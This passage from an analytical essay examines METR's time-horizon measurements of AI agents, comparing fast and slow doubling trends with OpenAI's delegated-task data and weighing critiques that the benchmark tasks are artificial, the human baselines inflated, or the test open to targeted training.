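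The 26.7 hours is also far above the four-month trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was between 10 and 15 minutes, depending on the suite, and doubling that every 122 days gives four to six hours on 1 September. That is 20 to 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's comparison with the scenario *AI 2027*, which gives ratios of 111 and 114, is even less relevant to the four-month trend, because growth in that scenario speeds up over time.

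Two of the three objections Naam lists to his argument are that the Epoch index might be the wrong measure and that some of the tasks might be impossible. Impossible tasks would matter a great deal at 80%. If 15% of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%. The 80% horizon would be about 33 minutes instead of 16, and the 50% horizon 3.5 hours instead of 2.2. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, no model could exceed 80% at any length.

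The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude. The share cannot be converted into a task horizon, so nobody outside the company can test the objection.

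Even a large gap between the horizon on the test and the horizon on real work is little evidence about how fast either one grows. If the horizon on real work were always one sixteenth of the horizon on the test, both would have the same doubling time, and real work would trail the test by four doublings, or 16 months on the four-month trend. METR's 2025 study of other domains found this pattern for work done through a computer's screen.

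Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. The separate-slope fit supports this at 80%. At 50% it gives a five-month doubling time, which would widen the gap only slowly, and the single-slope fit shows no widening. Naam makes a strong case that the chart overstates the length of work AI can take over, but his claim about the growth rate needs better data on short tasks.

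### Work that no program can score

The new suite behind METR's November update included tasks that test judgment in AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A plausible reason for the weakness is that reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

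These results cannot give a doubling time, because models that are nearly good enough and models that are nowhere near could both score zero useful evaluations. METR would need repeated scores above zero to measure growth. OpenAI's interviews give a small hint of progress. Researchers there complained about agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

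The benefit to researchers is clearer on tasks where progress is easy to measure. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a single task with an unusually clear goal, since a script's running time is easy to measure.

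The pilot measured the human time spent prompting, waiting and checking, which a time horizon leaves out. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. Some work is also worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. Even if the horizon at a 50% success rate doubles every four months, the amount of work people hand over to AI could therefore grow much more slowly.

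### Were the tasks too artificial?

Critics had raised the difference between the test and real work long before the November data. In *Against the METR graph*, in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argued that METR's tasks were contrived and the human completion times it used were inflated. METR had itself listed ways its tasks are easier than real ones. A program scores them, no other people or agents are involved, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment changes only when the model changes it. When METR rated its tasks for messiness in the March 2025 paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thought this should have been the headline result.

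His argument predicts a wide gap between test horizons and real work, and the OpenAI data support this. But agents still improved at messy work: by October 2026, they were finishing 46% and 35% of the longer tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them, about double and nearly triple the March rates, respectively.

Witkin's objection to the human times bears more directly on the two trends. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, paid them by the hour with bonuses for speed, and got about three successful attempts per task in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the suite. The recruits often lacked the relevant background. On problems from METR's own codebase, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits. Witkin expected that using experts would reduce the measured times most for long tasks, since very short tasks can hardly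 get shorter, and that this would lengthen the doubling time.

In an extreme case, the hired professionals would have taken 5 times as long as experts on one-hour tasks and 18 times as long on the longest ones. The horizon growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the 40-hour frontier of November 2026 would then shrink by 1.8 doublings, and the doubling time would rise from 119 days to about 183, or six months, which is closer to the slow trend than to the fast one. But the range of 5 to 18 comes from a few problems in one codebase, and nobody has shown that the advantage of experts grows with task length. ErnestScribbler's robustness check does not settle the matter, because it could not test for differences in the skill of the people METR assigned to harder tasks.

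The same figures might explain much of the gap in level. If people who know the code are 5 to 18 times faster, a task that METR rates at 40 hours would take them between 2.2 and 8 hours. The October horizon at OpenAI was 2.2 to 2.5 hours, at the bottom of that range. OpenAI's expected times probably refer to people who know the company's work well, whereas METR designs its tasks to need little context. If so, part of the gap comes from whose working time is used as the baseline, and that part would stay roughly constant as models improve.

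One reader of Witkin's article replied that such critiques are most useful when they include concrete predictions. The reader pointed to an earlier claim that exponential growth would not extend beyond software, which METR's study of other domains had probably refuted.

### Could companies have trained towards the test?

*How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' horizons during 2025. METR had published the subject of each one, and most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A company could commission similar problems for training, or already be training on them for commercial reasons, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon.

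The post also argued that the exponential trend came almost automatically from the S-shaped curve. In the comments, a METR employee replaced the S-curve with a crude straight line, which fit some models very poorly but still produced exponential growth. The employee thought the trend arose because METR's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rise at a steady rate. Another commenter estimated horizons only from tasks of nearby lengths and got wider intervals but a similar trend. The small number of tasks made individual scores unreliable but did not create the trend.

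If training on a few known topics were enough to raise a model's score substantially, a company behind the frontier could have jumped ahead. The post named Kimi and DeepSeek as candidates, but METR's results show no such jump. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 58 minutes in late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic set the later records. This is weak evidence against the theory, since neither Chinese company is known to have tried.

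The post suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task of two to four hours because there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests, and companies were then cautious about teaching models a potentially dangerous skill. If so, the forecasts' starting horizon was too short, and some later growth came from relaxing that caution. Starting from 90 minutes instead of 60 would lengthen the doubling time through November 2026 from 119 days to 134, still much closer to four months than to seven.

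If the gains came from narrow training, they should also have disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. METR's first enlargement of the suite tested this poorly because the new tasks came from the same collection. Leaving out the public tasks tested it better, and moved Opus 4.6 from well above the four-month trend to almost exactly on it. The horizon also kept doubling every 3.6 months on the November 2026 suite, which has much longer tasks.

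OpenAI's rising success rates are evidence against the strongest version of the worry, because they come from work that METR did not design. They are weaker evidence about skills that companies are not training for, since the delegated tasks are coding and machine-learning research. METR explained in its January note that a better test would not fully solve the problem. Any task that a program can grade can also become a training exercise, so a test that did not overstate the models' abilities at all would have to be more realistic than the exercises the companies build.
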